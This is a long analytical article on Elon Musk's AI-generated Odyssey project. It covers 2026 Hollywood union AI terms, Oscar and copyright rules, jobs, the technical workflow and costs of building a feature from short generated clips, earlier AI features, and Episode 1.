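The contract has separate rules for digital replicas, which are computer versions of real actors, and "Synthetics", which are generated figures that resemble nobody in particular. Producers generally need an actor's consent to make and use a replica. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) sets out the new terms. The protections now also cover replicas that a producer builds from ordinary footage, without scanning the actor. If the actor supplies a ready-made replica, the producer must pay at least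 the union's daily minimum, roughly $1,280, plus residuals (further payments when a film is reused), whereas previously the two sides could agree on any fee. From July 2027, new productions will also need consent before using a replica to dub an actor into another language.

A figure counts as a Synthetic only if generative AI created it, the producer has hired no human for the role, and it gives the clear impression of being a real performer, as its makers intended. It also must not resemble any identifiable person or have a human voice. Producers who want to use a Synthetic must notify the union and bargain. Producers have also stated that they don't intend to put one in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film, which they must show in comparison with both a living actor and a digital replica. If they break the terms, the union can go to arbitration and seek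 more money than an actor would have earned.

Observers had expected the union to ask for a "Tilly tax", named after Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated actress created by the company Particle6. The tax would have required a producer using a Synthetic to pay a fund the amount a human performer would have cost. According to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections*, the studios refused because none of them was using such performers yet. The contract doesn't define "significant additional value". Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, expects each dispute to take about a month and thinks the delay and uncertainty will deter producers.

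If Universal wanted to make an *Odyssey* with generated performers under this contract, it would have to work around the restriction on Synthetics in human roles. Crabtree-Ireland mentions the reasons producers usually give for using a Synthetic, such as a stunt too dangerous for a human or a character who is artificial in the story. Neither would justify a generated Penelope. A generated Cyclops would be easier to justify because the role isn't human. Universal could also hire actors to voice generated bodies, which would put those bodies outside the definition of a Synthetic. The voice actors would have union terms, but the restriction would no longer protect the people who might have appeared on screen. This looks like a serious gap, although the union could still challenge the practice in arbitration.

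### The writers' and directors' contracts

The writers kept the terms they had won after their 2023 strike. Under those terms, AI can't be credited as a writer, and a studio can't require a writer to use it. A writer may use it with the studio's consent, and the studio must disclose any AI-generated material it gives a writer to rewrite.

If a studio sells an unaffiliated company a licence to train a publicly available commercial AI system on writers' scripts, the new clause requires it to notify the Writers Guild of America (WGA) and, on request, discuss any payment (WGA, 2026). A studio that trained a private system on its own scripts wouldn't have to give this notice, though the guild can ask for meetings twice a year about how studios use AI.

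The actors and directors have similar rights to notice. None of the unions won an automatic share of the licensing revenue. TheWrap's *DGA Unveils New Labor Contract Details* reports that the studios said they hadn't yet worked out how to earn steady revenue from such licences. That is a reasonable excuse in 2026, but it may not stay reasonable until the contracts end in 2030.

The Directors Guild of America (DGA) kept a 2023 rule that only a person can do directors' work. DGA highlights from that year also state that AI "does not constitute a person" and that employers must consult the director before using it on creative elements. Under the new contract, studios must tell directors during hiring talks whether and how a project will use AI, and must pay for a training programme. The director also controls any generated footage. The DGA's *Episodic Director Creative Rights* (2026) states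 this rule as "footage is footage", whether it comes from a camera or a computer.

These terms allow for directors working with generated pictures. They could still conflict with a tool like Grok's video agent, because someone who types one request and accepts the result has left much of the directing to software.

### Would the contracts bind Musk's film?

The three unions' AI rules almost certainly do not apply to Musk's Odyssey film. A union contract binds the companies that sign it or authorise someone to sign for them. The writers' agreement, for example, covers three television networks and the companies in an attached list. There is no public sign that SpaceXAI or its London-based partner, Wonder Studios, has signed with any of the three unions.

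The unions have some indirect power over producers who haven't signed union contracts. SAG-AFTRA forbids its members to work for such producers anywhere in the world, and the writers' and directors' unions have similar rules. If SpaceXAI wanted a well-known American actor to voice Odysseus, it would probably need a union contract for the production. It wouldn't need one if all the performers were AI-generated and the crew was non-union.

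British law doesn't fill the gap, and Equity, the British actors' union, also relies on agreements with producers. In a December 2025 ballot, 99% of its voting members said they were prepared to refuse digital scanning on set. Their refusal could put strong pressure on a production that needs actors, but it wouldn't affect a film made without scanning anyone.

### The Oscars

In 2025 the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences adopted a rule that AI tools "neither help nor harm" a film's chances of a nomination. Voters consider how central a human was to the creative authorship, according to the Academy's *Awards Rules and Campaign Promotional Regulations Approved for 98th Oscars*. UNB's *Oscars body sets AI rules, expands international film eligibility for 2027 awards* reports that this still applies to the 2027 ceremony, but wrongly presents the 2026 rules as the Academy's first on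 AI.

On 1 May 2026, the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences limited acting awards to roles "demonstrably performed by humans with their consent" and required screenplays to have human authors. It can also ask any film's makers how they used AI. TheWrap's *Oscars Rule Changes Ban AI Actors and Overhaul International Submission Process* called the changes the Academy's strongest dismissal of AI contributions so far. That is fair for acting and writing, but the Academy set no general limit on AI-generated images.

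A film with only generated performers would therefore be in a mixed position:

| Award | Could the film compete? |
|---|---|
| Acting | No |
| Adapted Screenplay | Yes, if people wrote the script |
| Best Picture and Directing | In principle, with voters weighing the human contribution |
| Film Editing, Sound and Music | In principle, for work that people did |
| Visual Effects | In principle, and perhaps the most natural fit |
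| Cinematography and Production Design | No announced ban, but the makers would need to show what a person designed |
| Costume Design | Only if a costume designer conceived the clothes |
| Makeup and Hairstyling | No, because the award is for work on a performer's actual face, hair or body |
| Casting | Hardly, since nobody cast the performers |
| Animated Feature | Doubtful |
| International Feature | Not with mainly English dialogue |

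An AI-generated film may not qualify as animation under the Academy's definition. *Special Rules for the Animated Feature Film Award* (Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences, 2024) requires movement and performances to be created with a "frame-by-frame technique". A video generator works on all the frames of a clip together, so a literal reader would exclude it. But computer animators also set a few key poses and let software fill in the frames between them, and their work still counts as animation. A better test is how much control a person has over the movement, and someone who only writes prompts has very little.

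To be eligible for Best Picture, SpaceXAI's film would also have to meet the inclusion standards that Musk attacked, though it could do so without changing who appears on screen.

Timing is probably a bigger obstacle than any of this. A film needs a qualifying cinema release by 31 December 2026 to compete at the next ceremony, so one that went straight to X would be ineligible no matter how it was made. General entries closed on 12 November, and SpaceXAI has announced neither a release nor an entry.

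Even a later cinema release could be ineligible for an Oscar. The Academy has long let filmmakers show only ten minutes of a film, or a tenth of its running time if that is shorter, outside cinemas before its release. Episode 1 would fit within the nine minutes allowed for a 90-minute film, but a second episode of the same length would exceed the limit if the film reused the footage.

### Who could own the film?

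Anyone can film Homer's story without permission because the poem is in the public domain, but a translation has its own copyright. Samuel Butler's 1900 English prose version is free to use, but Emily Wilson's 2017 translation isn't. A filmmaker can take the bow, the bed and the Cyclops from Wilson's book, since they are Homer's, but needs permission to copy her sentences into the dialogue. Drafting a script with a chatbot adds a risk, because the software may repeat a modern translator's line without identifying its source. Similarly, Musk's team can use everything Nolan took from Homer, but not Nolan's own dialogue or the scenes he invented.

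Ownership of the finished film is harder to settle. In the United States, the leading case is *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied to register the copyright in a picture and named his machine as its only author. The Copyright Office refused, and in March 2025 a federal appeals court agreed that a copyrighted work needs a human author. The court didn't decide how much a person must contribute, because Thaler had listed no human author. The Supreme Court declined to take the case in March 2026.

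The Copyright Office had addressed that question in a January 2025 report. It concluded that prompts alone, with the technology then available, don't give users enough control to be considered authors of the result, partly because the same prompt can produce many different pictures. But copyright can protect what people add. If an artist draws Odysseus and the drawing remains recognisable in a generated clip, copyright protects the artist's contribution. It can also protect an editor's creative selection and arrangement of clips, and changes that people make to the pictures.

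Copyright would probably protect only parts of an AI *Odyssey* in the United States. Its makers could own the rights to a human-written script, human-composed music and the edited film as a whole. Copying the complete film would infringe those rights, but copying one generated shot of a ship might not, if nobody had contributed more than a prompt. Studios make a lot of their money from sequels and merchandise, so they have reason to worry that anyone might be free to copy a hero's generated face. Basing the face on reference images drawn by a person would strengthen a studio's claim to it.

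British law gives the makers more protection. Under the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, if a computer-generated literary, dramatic, musical or artistic work has no human author, its legal author is whoever made "the arrangements necessary" for its creation. Protection lasts 50 years from the end of the year in which the work was made. The government has proposed removing the rule, but it is still in force.

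Films don't depend on this rule. The Act defines a film as a recording, made by any means, that can produce moving images, and names the producer and the principal director as its authors. Wonder Studios could therefore probably claim film copyright in Britain even for shots made from prompts alone. In practice, the contracts between SpaceXAI, Wonder Studios and the director would decide which of them owned it, but they couldn't create an American copyright where US law recognises none.

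### Film jobs

Film workers had lost a lot of work before Musk made his promise. Los Angeles County had about 142,000 film industry jobs at the end of 2022 and roughly 100,000 two years later, according to federal labour figures that newspapers reported in 2025. FilmLA, which handles filming permits in the area, counted 19,694 days of location shooting in 2025, about 16% fewer than in 2024. In 2026 the WGA blamed an "industry contraction" for the strain on its members' health fund. Technicolor, the French owner of the visual effects company MPC, had employed around 10,000 people worldwide before it collapsed in February 2025.

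AI probably caused little of this. Most of the Los Angeles losses came before late 2025, when OpenAI and xAI released generators that could make video with sound. The 2023 strikes, cuts by streaming companies and cheaper locations abroad explain the timing better, and Technicolor had been in financial trouble for years. The directors' union got studio executives to agree to lobby for a federal tax incentive to bring filming back to the United States, which suggests it doesn't think software took most of the jobs.

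In a survey of 300 entertainment executives, published in 2024 by the consulting firm CVL Economics, three-quarters said generative AI had already helped to cut or merge jobs in their divisions. The firm estimated that AI would disrupt about 204,000 American entertainment jobs within three years. Groups representing animators and concept artists commissioned the work. Executives' forecasts aren't counts of dismissals, but they matter because executives decide whom to hire.

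The optimistic argument is that cheap tools make it possible to produce films that nobody could otherwise afford. For example, in July 2025 Netflix's co-chief executive, Ted Sarandos, said that the makers of the Argentine series *El Eternauta* had used generative AI for a collapsing building and finished the shot ten times faster than with ordinary effects. He also said the series couldn't have afforded the shot otherwise. If so, the tool took no work from effects artists on that shot. But a Hollywood film that already pays for collapsing buildings could use the same tool to hire fewer people.

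Whether the gains outweigh the losses depends on how many more films people will pay for. If AI cuts the paid work on a typical film to a tenth, the industry must make ten times as many films to keep the same amount of paid work. Filmmakers could easily produce that many, but audiences don't have ten times as much time to watch them. Many of the new films would presumably be unpaid or earn almost nothing, as most online video does. Cheap tools could therefore let far more people make films, but fewer make a living from it.

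AI filmmaking gives a writer with a good script and no money a chance to film it. It offers much less to costume makers, carpenters and extras, because a generated film doesn't need sewing, built sets or crowds. Many of the people who worked on Nolan's film had jobs like these.

Musk's *Odyssey* has probably put hardly anyone out of work. No studio was going to pay for a second large film of the poem in 2026, and the project has employed at least a few people. Film workers have more to fear if the film succeeds and persuades studios to make their next epic the same way.

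## Making a long film from short clips

Making an AI-generated *Odyssey* means building at least 90 minutes of film from clips that last 15 seconds or less. Several small teams had made feature-length films this way by December 2026, though none of them adapted Homer. The work has a lot in common with animation. People plan every shot, prepare pictures for it, and throw away most of what the generator produces.

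### Why the clips are short

The number of comparisons a generator has to make grows with the square of a clip's length. A ninety-minute film lasts 5,400 seconds, the length of 360 clips of 15 seconds each. Generating it in a single run would take 360 × 360 = 129,600 times as many comparisons as generating one clip, while generating 360 separate clips would take 360 times as many. The single run would therefore need 360 times as many comparisons as the separate clips. *Vorch-Director* (2026), a paper on interactive video stories, says even a minute of video is infeasible in a single run of this kind.

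The usual way round this is to extend a video piece by piece. The program generates a few seconds, then uses the most recent frames to guide the next few seconds. This keeps the computation per second manageable, but mistakes carry over. *Reference Forcing* (2026) gives the example of a red jacket that slowly turns orange. If each five-second extension made the colours 1% stronger, they would be almost 20% too strong after 18 extensions, or a minute and a half.

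The drift comes partly from training. Engineers typically train these networks to continue clean footage, but in use a network has to continue its own slightly faulty output. *Clean Forcing* (2026) measured how far a faulty history throws off the network's estimates at each step of noise removal. About 95% of the error was the same whatever noise the program started from. This is encouraging because a correction can be learned for a regular error but not for a random one. But none of the older remedies tested in the paper reduced the drift at 50 seconds.

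*Trajectory Forcing* (2026) guides each stretch of video with the rough intermediate versions from the previous stretch's noise-removal steps, as well as the finished frames that are normally used alone. The rough versions contain extra information about how the picture came together. In a test on 30-second videos, six times as long as those in training, image quality differed by 1.38 points between the first and last segments. The gap was 2.21 for an earlier method, Self Forcing, and 4.36 for another, Causal Forcing, whose colours visibly shifted after 15 seconds. Over long videos, though, the paper reports a trade-off between smooth, steady motion and sharp frames that follow the prompt.

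*Reference Forcing* goes much further, producing two-hour videos in one pass with people and backgrounds that stay stable throughout. As the network makes new frames, it uses stored numbers that describe recent ones. The method pulls those numbers back towards the matching ones from the opening frames, before anything had drifted, and it also relies on a change in training. The videos are longer than many feature films, but the test prompts came from MovieGenBench, a collection of short scene descriptions, so each result is presumably a very long scene and not a story.

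A director seldom needs such a scene anyway, except perhaps for an unbroken conversation or a slow camera move across Odysseus's hall. For the rest of the film, making separate clips match is harder.

### From script to finished film

The film first needs a script. By the industry's rule of thumb, a page of script fills a minute of screen time, so a 90-minute film needs about 90 pages. A chatbot can draft them, but a person should make choices such as when the audience learns that the beggar in the bow contest is Odysseus in disguise. In Homer, the audience knows before the suitors do.

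A shot list then divides the scene into shots and gives each one a subject, a place, a camera position and a length. Four minutes of the contest might need 60 shots, such as a suitor warming the bow at the fire to soften it, the beggar's hands on the wood, and the arrow in flight. Researchers have begun to automate this step. The system in *InfinityStory* (2026) breaks a story into chapters, locations, scenes and shots, and ties each scene to one location so that the background stays the same between shots. In the experiments for *VOL-Agent* (2026), the language model GPT-6.1 Sol did the planning and directed the image and video generators.

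The reference images come next. An artist draws them, or an image generator produces candidates for someone to choose from. Odysseus needs several sets, because he appears as a warrior, a castaway and an old beggar, and viewers have to recognise the same man each time. The hall needs pictures from more than one side. Historical research has to be done by this point, because if a reference image shows a helmet from the wrong century, the mistake will appear in every shot that uses it.

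An image generator uses these pictures to make a still for each shot, usually its opening frame. People check that the bow is in the right hand and that there are twelve axes. Mistakes are easiest to fix at this stage because anyone can retouch a still. *STAGE* (2025) uses two stills per shot, one for the start and one for the end, and the video generator fills in the movement between them. This gives a director more control over how the shot ends, though the filled-in part can contain inconsistencies.

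The video generator then animates the still. The user describes what should move and how the camera should follow it. In a common design, the network receives the still as a clean first frame and removes noise from all the others, so the beggar looks right when the shot begins. Errors are more likely when he turns round, because the still doesn't show his back and the network has to fill it in based on similar training videos. The directors of *Hell Grind*, an AI feature made on the video platform Higgsfield, often wrote prompts of about 3,000 words, according to Creative Bloq's *The future is one person making a whole film*. These prompts covered the lens, the lighting and the law of gravity, including the instruction "no floating props".

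Even a good prompt needs repeated takes, because each run starts from different noise. Suppose a third of all takes are usable. The chance of getting at least one usable take from n attempts is then

1 − (2/3)^n,

or about 87% for five attempts. In a film of 1,350 shots, almost 180 would still lack a usable take after five tries each. The director then has to change the prompt, change the still or do without the shot. According to *xAI’s Cost-Effective Video Generator*, the company's early partners said good quality was no use to them if delays and prices made repeated attempts impractical.

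Software can do some of the choosing. *VOL-Agent* includes an automatic critic, which picked the better of two takes in the tests. A program like this can probably check whether the string is on the bow, but the director has to judge whether the beggar looks dangerous enough.

A video generator can produce dialogue along with the picture, but the voice may then change between clips. Filmmakers can instead record an actor or use a separate voice generator, then have lip-sync software redraw the mouth to match the audio. Long speeches in close-up are the hardest case, and Odysseus gives many long speeches. Directors can avoid some of the difficulty by showing the listener, as they have long done in conventional films.

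Music has to continue across the cuts. If each clip kept its own music, the tune would change every few seconds, so the makers remove it and put one continuous piece under the scene. A composer or a music generator can create this piece. The murmur of the suitors also has to be replaced with one continuous track.

The editor selects the best four seconds of a six-second take, cutting away before an error appears, such as a finger merging with the bowstring. Someone also adjusts the colours so that shots from separate runs look as if they were filmed on the same afternoon. Enlargement software then raises the resolution. A 4K frame has nine times as many pixels as a 720p frame, and the software invents plausible detail to fill the extra pixels, which can subtly change a face. It makes sense to enlarge the footage after the edit, when most of it has been discarded.

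### Keeping people and places consistent

Much recent research tries to preserve details that a video generator would otherwise lose between runs. *VideoMemory* (2026) stores descriptions of characters, props and backgrounds. It retrieves the ones it needs before each shot and updates them afterwards if the story has changed something. In one demonstration, a feather looks the same in shots 2, 10 and 12, despite changes of scene and angle. *OneStory* (2025) instead selects the most relevant frames from all the earlier shots and uses them to guide the next. It produces ten-shot videos about a minute long.

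Tests of these systems are still short compared with a film. *EntityBench* (2026), from a team that includes ByteDance researchers, is one of the more demanding. It contains 140 episodes with 2,491 shots in total, drawn from real stories, and lists which characters, objects and locations belong in each shot. The longest episodes have 50 shots, and a character or object may be absent for as many as 48 before it returns. A 90-minute *Odyssey* with 1,350 shots would be 27 times as long as those episodes, and Penelope might be off screen for several hundred shots in the middle.

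Consistency is also hard to score fairly. Several older tests measured how similar two shots looked, so a system could raise its score by repeating the previous camera angle. *CaT-Movie* (2026) counts a character as consistent across a cut only if the cut shows the planned new view. It also requires changes to last, so a man wounded in one shot must still be wounded when he returns. Its 92 test stories each have 6 to 12 shots and run for a minute at most. The automatic judge agreed fairly well with checked human answers, at 0.70 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. It did worst on scenes where the camera turns to show an unseen side of the location.

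Backgrounds gave trouble in *Any Time, Any Space* (2026) too. This system keeps a running record of the story's world and uses it to guide every shot. Human viewers rated the results, apparently out of five:

| Quality | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Follows the script | 4.40 |
| Characters stay consistent | 4.22 |
| Visual appeal | 4.10 |
| Story holds together | 3.77 |
| Backgrounds stay consistent | 3.62 |

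By these ratings, keeping a hero's face the same is no longer the weakest point, but other parts of a performance can still change between shots. *PersonaShot* (2026) scored leading generators on about 1,000 multi-shot segments with 16 measures. Even in attractive videos, a person's physical state often reset at a cut or their mood changed abruptly. In an *Odyssey* film, a shipwrecked man might be soaked in one shot and dry in the next.

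Part of Homer's poem suits these tools well. On the voyage, Odysseus visits one island after another and seldom returns, so each place has to stay consistent for only a few minutes. The second half is much harder because so much of it happens in a single hall full of suitors, which the audience sees from every side. A film set mostly at sea would be easier to make, but it would distort the proportions of the poem, since the voyage is only a small part of it.

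### What the film would cost

A 90-minute film would have 1,350 shots if each lasted four seconds, which is close to the pace of the June trailer. Generating five six-second takes of each shot would produce 40,500 seconds of video and cost $10,125 at Grok Imagine's public price of $0.25 per second for 1080p.

The running time and the price are known quantities. The length of a shot, the number of takes and the length of a take are assumptions, and the number of takes matters most. On *Hell Grind*, the makers generated 16,181 clips to get the 253 shots of the first 25 minutes, or about 64 for every shot they kept. Each clip lasted about 15 seconds. The same habits would make the *Odyssey* far more expensive:

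| | Five short takes | At *Hell Grind*'s rate |
|---|---|---|
| Shots | 1,350 | 1,350 |
| Takes per shot | 5 | 64 |
| Seconds per take | 6 | 15 |
| Video generated | 11¼ hours | 360 hours |
| Cost at 720p ($0.14 per second) | $5,670 | $181,440 |
| Cost at 1080p ($0.25 per second) | $10,125 | $324,000 |

These sums leave out the cost of the stills, the voices and the enlargement. They are also based on four-second shots, while those in *Hell Grind* averaged nearly six seconds. With six-second shots, the *Odyssey* would need only 900 of them, though each take would have to be longer. None of this changes the comparison with Nolan's film much, because even $324,000 is about 0.13% of what his production cost.

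Generating the takes needn't take long either. The faster edition of version 1.5 produces a 720p take in 25 seconds, so 6,750 takes would need 47 hours if run one after another, and a company can run many at once.

Labour is the bigger expense, and the estimate for it is much rougher. If each shot takes two hours of human work, including the still, the prompts and the choice of take, the shots will take 2,700 hours. The script, reference images, voices, music and editing might add another 1,300, for a total of 4,000. At $50 an hour, wages come to $200,000, about 20 times the cost of generating the video in the cheaper case. Ten people working 40-hour weeks could finish in ten weeks if they were already skilled at the work and the script didn't change during production.

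### AI features before Musk's

One person had already made a feature with AI. The filmmaker Hooroo Jackson released *DreadClub: Vampire's Verdict*, an animated film about an outlaw romance with a suspected vampire, on 3 July 2024. According to Jackson's page for the film, it cost $405 and took six months to make, and AI tools produced all the pictures, performances, sound and music. The page also describes it as the first fully AI animated feature. Several later films are billed as other firsts, usually in narrower categories.

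*Hell Grind* is a 95-minute fantasy about four street thieves who travel to hell. A team of 15 in Kazakhstan made it, reportedly in 14 days, for about $500,000, of which $400,000 went on computing. Creative Bloq pointed out that it played at a side event near the Cannes Film Festival in May 2026, although many news reports said it opened at the festival itself. The site compared this to a band that hires the back room of a pub in Glastonbury and claims to have played at the music festival there.

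The team may have been able to make the film in 14 days. If the whole film needed takes at the same rate as the first 25 minutes, the team generated about 61,500 clips, or roughly 290 a day for each person. Watching 290 clips of 15 seconds takes about 73 minutes. Writing the prompts would take longer, but one prompt can produce many takes. Still, the makers first planned a series, so some preparation may have come before the 14 days began.

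The budget is also hard to interpret. Higgsfield produced the film to advertise its own platform, and No Film School's *Watch the Trailer for the AI Sci-Fi Heist Feature Film* suggested that the figure reflects what the clips cost, or would cost, on that platform. Fortress of Solitude found the trailer "cold, lifeless" and cheap-looking, and reported that other viewers felt the same.

*Dreams of Violets*, a 74-minute drama about the killing of Iranian protesters, cost far less and was shown at the Tribeca Festival in New York on 10 June 2026. According to Fountain 0's *"Dreams of Violets" to World Premiere at Tribeca Festival*, a press release from the brothers who made the film, Ash Koosha worked on it at night for two months, Pooya Koosha handled the post-production, and the total cost was $2,000. At Grok's 720p price, $2,000 buys just under four hours of video, a little over three times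 the length of the film. The brothers either got good results in few attempts, paid less per second, or accepted takes a fussier director would have rejected. The figure can't include a normal wage for two months of work.

The press release for *Dreams of Violets* called the film "indistinguishable" from an independent film with human writers, directors and actors, but critics could tell the difference. Owen Gleiberman of *Variety*, quoted on the film's Rotten Tomatoes page, thought it "mostly a bust" as a movie but better as a demonstration of AI. The A.V. Club's *We watched Tribeca's AI snuff film so you don't have to* called it an insult to filmmakers and to the Iranians whose deaths it dramatises. TheWrap was kinder and found the reason for making the film more interesting than the method. According to AI Directory, Ash Koosha has objected to people describing the film as entirely AI's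 work, because people wrote the script, planned the staging and did the editing, sound and music.

The most ambitious example is *Gods Don't Give Gifts*, a science fiction film that opened in Los Angeles on 4 December. Its creator, Zack London, became known for AI-made shorts under the name Gossip Goblin, and Musk is one of his fans. CBS News' *First-ever fully AI movie hits theaters* (2026) reports that generative AI made every image in the film. Human actors supplied all the voices, and people made the music. London told CBS that a team of about 31 spent a year on it, working 60 hours a week. He denied having simply "clicked a button and out came a movie", according to Inquisitr's *Fable Studios' AI film 'Gods Don't Give Gifts'* (2026).

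This film is the best available test of whether people will pay to see such work in a cinema. Its producer said the trailer had about 16 million views by early November (Takahashi, 2026, *Grimes will star in AI film coming to theaters*). But younger audiences strongly resist the idea of AI-generated films, as Cheng (2026) noted in *AI Film 'Gods Don't Give Gifts' Hopes to Tap YouTube Following*. The first reactions were mixed (Camp, 2026, *First Theatrical AI Movie 'Gods Don't Give Gifts' Just Premiered*). Ticket sales from the wide release, due on 22 January 2027, will be better evidence of demand than those from the opening run in one city.

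In November the Academy declared the film ineligible for the animated feature Oscar, because its rules treat animation as a human craft. That makes an exception for an AI *Odyssey* very unlikely. The producer, Edward Saatchi, still presents the film to cinemas as animation, because he thinks they find that more natural.

The most prominent failure so far is the delay of *Critterz*, a family cartoon backed by OpenAI. It was meant to show that AI could cut the production of an animated feature from three years to about nine months, on a budget of less than $30 million. eWeek's *Hollywood’s Latest AI Experiment* reported that about 30 people were working on it, with human voices and sketches. The producers wanted to premiere it at Cannes in May 2026, but they had been using Sora, which OpenAI was closing down. They took some footage to buyers at the Cannes market instead, according to TNW's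 *Sora shutdown leaves Critterz at the Cannes market without its model*.

Bloomberg's *AI Film ‘Critterz’ Looks for Tech Partner After OpenAI* (2026) reported that by late May the producers were looking for a new AI partner and a distributor, and hoped to release the film in the first quarter of 2027. The closure may not explain the whole delay, but it shows the risk of tying a long film to one company's generator. Musk's film depends on Grok Imagine in the same way, though Grok Imagine's owner wants the film made.

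### Was 163 days long enough?

The other films' actual schedules provide a rough comparison for Musk's. The hours below assume four-hour evenings for *Dreams of Violets* and 12-hour days for *Hell Grind*. The *Dreams of Violets* total leaves out Pooya Koosha's work. For *Gods Don't Give Gifts*, the hours assume that all 31 people worked the whole year, which probably makes the total too high.

| Film | Working time | Approximate hours |
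|---|---|---|
| *Dreams of Violets* | One person, two months of evenings | 240 |
| *Hell Grind* | 15 people, 14 days | 2,500 |
| The *Odyssey* estimate above | Ten people, ten weeks | 4,000 |
| *Gods Don't Give Gifts* | About 31 people, one year | 97,000 |

Musk had a little over 23 weeks, in which a team working like the makers of *Hell Grind* could have produced 90 minutes of film several times over. To match the effort behind *Gods Don't Give Gifts*, SpaceXAI would have needed about 70 people working 60 hours a week from the night of the promise. That is a lot for a project with no announced director, though well within the means of a company like SpaceX. So the length and the date were feasible in July, but making a good film on that schedule would have been difficult.

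In one respect, the comparison makes an AI-made *Odyssey* look easier than it would be, because Homer's plot is much tighter. *Gods Don't Give Gifts* consists of four stories, and TheWrap describes *Dreams of Violets* as drifting instead of following a traditional narrative, so the audience doesn't expect every scene in either film to follow from the last. In the *Odyssey*, the old nurse recognises the disguised Odysseus by a scar on his leg, so the scar has to be there when she washes his feet and stay in the same place from shot to shot.

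The reviews offer little support for the chatbot Grok's guess that critics would like Musk's film. Critics objected to more than the glitches in *Dreams of Violets*, and a better generator wouldn't fix everything they disliked. But none of these films had anything like SpaceXAI's resources, and the tools improved a lot between May and December.

Musk's team also had less freedom to choose its tools. Higgsfield's platform offers models from several developers, including Google's Veo 3, and the Koosha brothers also combined several video models. Wonder Studios, which later made Episode 1, had worked the same way. In *Beyond the Loop*, it thanked Fal, Kling, ElevenLabs and Freepik for their tools for an earlier series of shorts. Kling is a rival video generator, so the July promise ruled it out this time.

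## Episode 1 and the state of the promise

Grok Imagine's account posted the video on X at about 3:23 p.m. New York time on 23 October, going by the post's identification number. That was a little under 94 days after Musk's promise. The post began, "Watch Episode 1 of our Odyssey series made with Grok Imagine." It called the video a "creative collaboration" with Wonder Studios and Dev Walker, and offered a "full breakdown of how it was done" if viewers asked for one. Two hours later Wonder Studios posted its own announcement, which included the line "Homer didn't have Grok. We do." Hawking (2026), in *Elon Musk's AI-Generated 'Odyssey' Is Here to Save Western Civilization*, quotes both posts. Musk also shared the episode, according to Loupia.

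Musk promised "a full-length movie" in July, but the October post offered a "series". Nobody explained the change. Someone could still join the episodes into a film, but a series can stop at any point without looking unfinished.

The wording about the tool had loosened too. In June the company said Thompson had made the *Odyssey* trailer "entirely with Grok Imagine 1.5". The later wording, "Made with Grok Imagine", would be true even if the voices, the music or the final enlargement came from other software, though it may just be shorthand.

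### What happens in the seven minutes

Episode 1 tells how Odysseus went to war, about twenty years before Homer's poem begins. GeekTyrant's *Elon Musk Challenges Christopher Nolan With an AI-Generated THE ODYSSEY* (2026) and Hawking describe much the same scenes. Odysseus argues about the coming war and angrily slams a table. He doesn't want to go, but Penelope, who calls him "my love", tells him it's his duty. A baby, presumably Telemachus, also appears. Greek warriors prepare for battle and shout "vengeance!", and a cocky crew member is sick over the side of a ship. The episode cuts between an older Telemachus learning to fight at home and his father at war.

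A narrator with a British accent supplies the background. TechCrunch's reviewer thought this part went on forever, according to a summary on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *Grok发布AI《奥德赛》七分钟短片，外媒称缺乏艺术性* (2026). The accent reminded the reviewer of fantasy video games and ordinary Hollywood epics from the past 25 years.

A narrator is convenient for anyone working with short clips, because the voice doesn't have to match anyone's lips and one recording can run across many cuts and connect them. Narration also lets the makers mention events they haven't shown. The drawback is that the audience hears about the quarrel that led to the war instead of watching it.

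### Wonder Studios and Dev Walker

The filmmaker Justin Hackney and the entrepreneur Xavier Collins founded Wonder Studios in 2025. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that they hope to make it the A24 of AI production, referring to the American company behind *Moonlight* and *Everything Everywhere All at Once*. The studio has more than $15 million in funding, according to its website. Some of the money came from unnamed people at AI companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which have both developed rivals to Grok Imagine.

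Another investor, the venture capital firm Blackbird, says in its *Investment Notes* (2025) that Wonder makes videos for paying clients, including the BBC and Sky, develops stories with rights holders, and produces some of its own. Wonder made an AI music video for the Scottish singer Lewis Capaldi with Google DeepMind, YouTube and Universal Music Group. Its own series, *Beyond the Loop*, had more than 1.5 million views by November 2025, and a second season was on the way. Blackbird has money in the company, so its praise is weak evidence, but the client list shows that SpaceXAI had found an experienced partner.

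None of that work was much like the *Odyssey*, though. *Beyond the Loop* is an anthology, so each film can have its own characters and places. A music video comes with a finished soundtrack and seldom needs dialogue. An epic about one man's journey needs a connected plot and characters whose faces and voices stay the same throughout.

Walker is a filmmaker who specialises in AI and posts on X as @glumlot_. In *Πανωλεθρία για την «Οδύσσεια» του Elon Musk με AI*, an article for a Greek technology site, Amprazis (2026) describes both Walker and the studio as well known in AI production. The coverage of Episode 1 mentions no earlier feature by Walker.

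### How they made it

The offer of a breakdown took up half of a very short news item, EconoTimes' *Grok Imagine Introduces Seven-Minute AI-Generated Version of ‘The Odyssey’* (2026). No breakdown seems to have become widely known since, although one could have appeared in a reply on X without any journalist noticing. SpaceXAI and Wonder Studios didn't respond to Quiroz-Gutierrez's requests for comment. The public therefore doesn't know who wrote the script, how many people worked on the episode, how many takes they threw away or whether an actor read the narration.

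Loupia writes that Walker and the studio edited the seven-minute episode from footage that Grok Imagine generated, so people at least chose and arranged the pictures. Because a single clip lasts 15 seconds at most, they needed at least 28 clips. If each shot lasts four seconds, as assumed earlier for a whole film, the episode has about 105 shots.

At the public price for 1080p, five six-second takes of each of those shots would cost about $790. If the makers generated 64 15-second takes of each shot, as the team behind *Hell Grind* did, the cost would be about $25,000. Even $25,000 would be no reason for SpaceXAI to stop at seven minutes.

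It is harder to tell whether the makers used other tools. Blackbird describes a program called StoryEngine, in which Wonder combines text, image and video generation in one workspace to spare filmmakers the "100-tab problem" of switching between separate browser tools. A studio that works this way has little reason to limit itself to one company's software, and Wonder had used several tools for *Beyond the Loop*. It might well have taken the voices or some of the still images from elsewhere. There is no evidence that it used another company's video, which would have broken the July promise.

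### Landscapes and faces

Even reviewers who disliked the episode praised some of its visuals. TechCrunch's reviewer found moments that could pass for real actors at sea, according to *Grok drops first seven minutes of AI-generated ‘Odyssey’*. 凤凰网 adds that the reviewer had expected something uglier and found it more impressive than other videos Musk had posted recently. GeekTyrant found the ships convincing and some of the landscapes impressive. Hawking, who liked almost nothing else about the episode, admitted that the landscapes look realistic and everyone has the right number of fingers, though he found the wide shots weaker.

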